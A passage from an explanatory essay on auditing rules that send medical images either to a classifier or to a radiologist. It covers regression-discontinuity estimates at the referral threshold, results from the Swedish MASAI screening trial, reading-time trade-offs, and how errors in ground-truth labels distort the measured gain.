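The formula assumes that the audited images are independent. When several images come from one patient, they are not independent, and Chatrath and colleagues recommend calculating the uncertainty by patient. They also keep the cases used to choose a threshold separate from those used to evaluate it. An audit needs the same separation, because a rule tuned on the audited images will look better on them than on new ones. Drift can change both error rates, so an audit from last year may not describe the system today.

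### When records contain both answers, or only one

Palomba and colleagues distinguish two situations according to what an evaluator can see. In both, the human has answered only the referred cases.

If the evaluator can also run the model on the referred cases, each case has both an expert's answer and the model's, so the evaluator can directly calculate A₁, the mean effect of referral on those cases. The paper's example is a platform that moderates hate speech, where running the model again costs little.

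In the other situation, the evaluator has the model's answers only for the cases the model kept. Running the model may be expensive, or its owner may not want to show an outside auditor predictions that the system never used. A hospital is in a similar position if its doctors used to diagnose everyone and a model now diagnoses some of the patients. No case has both the model's answer and an expert's, so even A₁ is unknown.

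For this situation, Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, a method that dates from a 1960 study of scholarships. Suppose the rule refers every image with a referral score of at least 0.70. An image that scores 0.69 and one that scores 0.71 are nearly alike, but the classifier classifies the first and the radiologist classifies the second. Any jump in accuracy at 0.70 is therefore the radiologist's accuracy minus the classifier's on images at the threshold, which is the case advantage there. The method estimates this jump by fitting a line to the accuracy on each side of the threshold, giving the most weight to cases near it, and measuring the gap between the two lines at 0.70.

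The calculation assumes that the classifier's accuracy and the experts' accuracy both change smoothly with the score. No one can check this directly, because each accuracy is observed on only one side of the referral threshold, but some tests can cast doubt on it. An evaluator can look for jumps in accuracy at false thresholds, where the decision-maker stays the same, or check whether cases cluster on one side of the real threshold.

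### What the jump at the threshold reveals

Palomba and colleagues tested seven referral methods on one artificial dataset and four real ones. The real tasks were sorting small photographs into ten classes, telling smooth galaxies from others, detecting offensive or hateful posts, and finding airspace opacities (cloudy areas of lung) on chest X-rays. The datasets contain a human answer for every test case, so the results also show what an audit would have found.

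The table shows results for the most accurate method on each dataset, with a target of referring half the cases. G is half the difference between the two mean effects, assuming the referral rate was exactly 50%.

| Dataset | Test cases (approx.) | Mean effect, all cases | Mean effect, referred cases | G | Jump at threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 10,000 | 0.083 | 0.406 | 0.162 | 0.288 |
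| Photographs | 2,000 | 0.018 | 0.073 | 0.028 | −0.020 |
| Galaxies | 2,000 | −0.100 | −0.045 | 0.028 | −0.206 |
| Hate speech | 5,000 | 0.031 | 0.091 | 0.030 | −0.092 |
| Chest X-rays | 880 | 0.039 | 0.140 | 0.051 | 0.125 |

(The 0.031 for hate speech replaces the 0.019 used earlier, which comes from the paper's text and doesn't match its detailed results. At 90% coverage, the correction lowers G from about 2.8 points to 2.6.)

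Of the five jumps, only the one for galaxies is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It is large and negative, yet G is positive. The human was less accurate than the model even on the referred half, so referring fewer galaxies would have made the system more accurate. But the human trailed the model by even more on the kept half, so referring the same number at random would have lowered accuracy further.

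The galaxy estimate also failed the checks. Palomba and colleagues found significant jumps at false thresholds, apparently because most of the referral scores were bunched around one value. The system's accuracy at other referral rates provides a rough check on the estimate. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 83.8% when the share of galaxies left to the model went from 40% to 60%. The human's advantage on the galaxies that moved from the human to the model was therefore about −0.032/0.2 = −0.16. So the estimate of −0.206 has the right sign and about the right size, though its assumption looks doubtful.

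The sign of the jump shows which way to move the threshold. If the jump is positive, referring slightly more cases reduces errors, and if it is negative, referring slightly fewer does. The jump is normally zero at the threshold that gives the fewest errors. A hospital that puts a price on the radiologist's time would compare the jump with that price instead of with zero.

The jump can't measure G because it comes from cases in the middle of the ranking, while G compares the averages on either side. If a radiologist were ten percentage points more accurate than the classifier on every image, the jump would be 0.10 at any threshold, but G would be zero. Using more than one threshold provides information about a slightly wider range of scores. If two similar hospitals use the same classifier with different thresholds, images with scores between the two go to the radiologist in one hospital and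 to the classifier in the other. With further assumptions about how similar the hospitals are, comparing accuracy on these images gives the radiologists' average advantage over that range.

An evaluator can also compare groups of patients when both answers are available on the referred cases. When the model kept 80% of the chest X-rays, referral raised accuracy on men's referred images by about 26 points. The effect for women was smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that referral benefits men but not women, which is too strong because only about 180 test images were referred, making each estimate imprecise, and they don't report a test of the difference. To compare the gain over random referral in men and women, the hospital would need to audit kept images from each group.

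### What a screening trial can show

The largest randomised evidence on sharing work between AI and radiologists comes from Sweden's MASAI breast screening trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In the trial, 105,934 women received either AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, designed so that about a tenth received each score. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

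The table combines cancer detection and workload from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed after screening has missed them, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last round.

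| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rate of interval cancers under AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial had set 1.20 as the highest acceptable ratio, so it showed that the new procedure was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but it did not show that the procedure was better. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, and the procedure required 44% fewer readings. Together, these results are strong evidence for replacing standard double reading with the whole AI-supported procedure.

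This study isn't evidence about G. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never had the final answer and its score decided only which mammograms got a second reader. More importantly, everyone in the comparison group got a second reader. A test against random referral would give both groups the same AI support and the same number of second readings, assigned by score in one group and at random in the other.

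Besides assigning readers, the AI showed radiologists its risk scores and marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 to 10. Radiologists were also told to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. These other parts of the procedure probably explain most of the 76 additional cancers detected, because removing second readings is unlikely to reveal more cancers unless second readers had often persuaded their colleagues to dismiss real ones.

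Choosing women for a second reading by their score would probably find more cancers than choosing them at random. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. They also cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the cancers that only a second reader finds follow the same pattern, second readings would find about 0.39 of them per 1,000 women if given to the top-scoring tenth, and 0.04 if given to a random tenth. But a new trial would need more than 800,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

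The comparison group could provide an answer with much less work. Two radiologists have already read those mammograms, and the researchers never ran the AI on them. At a rate of 0.44 per 1,000, second readers should have found about 23 cancers that the first reader missed. If the researchers now scored the stored images, they could count how many of the 23 had a score of 10. They should find about 20 if the score identifies the cases where a second reading helps, and about two if it does no better than random selection. They should also count the false alarms that second readers added or prevented. This analysis would measure the value of a second reading without AI marks, which may differ from its value with them.

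### Equal numbers of cases, unequal hours

The reading times from German screening suggested that a lottery could refer more cases than a rule in the same number of hours. To allow for this, let t₁ be the average time the expert spends on a referred case and t the average over all cases. In the time that the rule uses, a lottery could refer a share d·t₁/t of the cases. The rule's gain over that larger lottery is

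G − d × (t₁/t − 1) × E[A].

Suppose the hard cases take twice as long as the easy ones. Then t₁/t is 2/1.2, and random referral can cover a third of the cases in the same expert time, instead of a fifth. For the expert who errs on 6% of all cases, the gain falls from 0.056 to 0.048. For the expert who errs on 2% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, it falls by more than half, from 0.0112 to 0.0053. That gain disappears if hard cases take three and a third times as long as easy ones. But if an expert is worse than the model on average, random referral adds errors, so there is no reason to spend the extra time on it.

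When expert time is the limit, the best rule ranks cases by case advantage per minute. An image on which the radiologist prevents 0.05 errors in one minute should come before one on which the radiologist prevents 0.10 in four minutes. Recording reading times during an audit takes almost no extra work and provides the times needed for this ranking.

The Swedish trial measured workload in readings, not hours. If examinations with a score of 10 take twice as long to read as the others, the AI-supported procedure would save about 41% of reading time, compared with 45% if all examinations take equally long. The difference is small because the procedure still saves one reading on each of the other 90% of examinations. Neither estimate includes the time radiologists spent looking at the AI's marks.

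### When experts decide what is true

An audit counts errors against a true label, which often comes from other experts. In the galaxy data, the label was the majority vote of 30 people, and the "expert" was one of the same 30, drawn at random. An expert error there means only that one person disagreed with the majority.

Random mistakes in the labels make the measured gain somewhat too small. If a share ε of yes-or-no labels is wrong, regardless of what the classifier or the radiologist answered, every measured advantage is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, and so is G. With 5% of labels wrong, a gain of 0.056 is measured as 0.050. The reduction is larger if the mistakes are concentrated among the referred cases.

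Label errors distort the measured gain much more if the people who make the labels share the expert's mistakes. In the hospital, the struggling radiologist makes 45 errors on the 200 referred images and 15 on the other 800, and the true gain is −0.3 percentage points. Suppose the labels repeat a third of those errors, and the radiologist and the classifier err independently within each group. The radiologist now appears to make 30 errors on the referred images and 10 on the others. The classifier appears to make more errors, because it is counted wrong on about a third of the images where it was right and the radiologist was wrong. The measured gain is then +1.3 points, so the referral rule appears to beat random referral when it actually does worse. A hospital that stores the radiologist's final answer as the true label creates an extreme version of this problem, because the radiologist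 can never be counted wrong on a referred image.

Biopsies and later diagnoses are safer, but they may be available for some patients and not others. If nobody follows up patients whom the classifier has cleared, its missed diagnoses among the kept images are never found, so A₀ looks smaller than it is and G looks larger. The Swedish researchers confirmed cancers with tissue samples and followed women for two years to find cancers that screening had missed.

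Even with a confirmed diagnosis, experts may have to decide whether a miss counts as an error, because some interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked back at 46 cases and classified 17% as clear misses, 41% as not visible and the rest as showing minimal signs. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists judged 31% of 119 interval cancers to be potentially missed. The two studies used different groups of women and different definitions, so the figures don't show how much radiologists disagree. But if a hospital counts only visible cancers as errors, the result depends partly on its reviewers' judgment. The hospital should choose reviewers other than the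 radiologist under audit, and should not show them the answers or tell them whether the rule referred the case.
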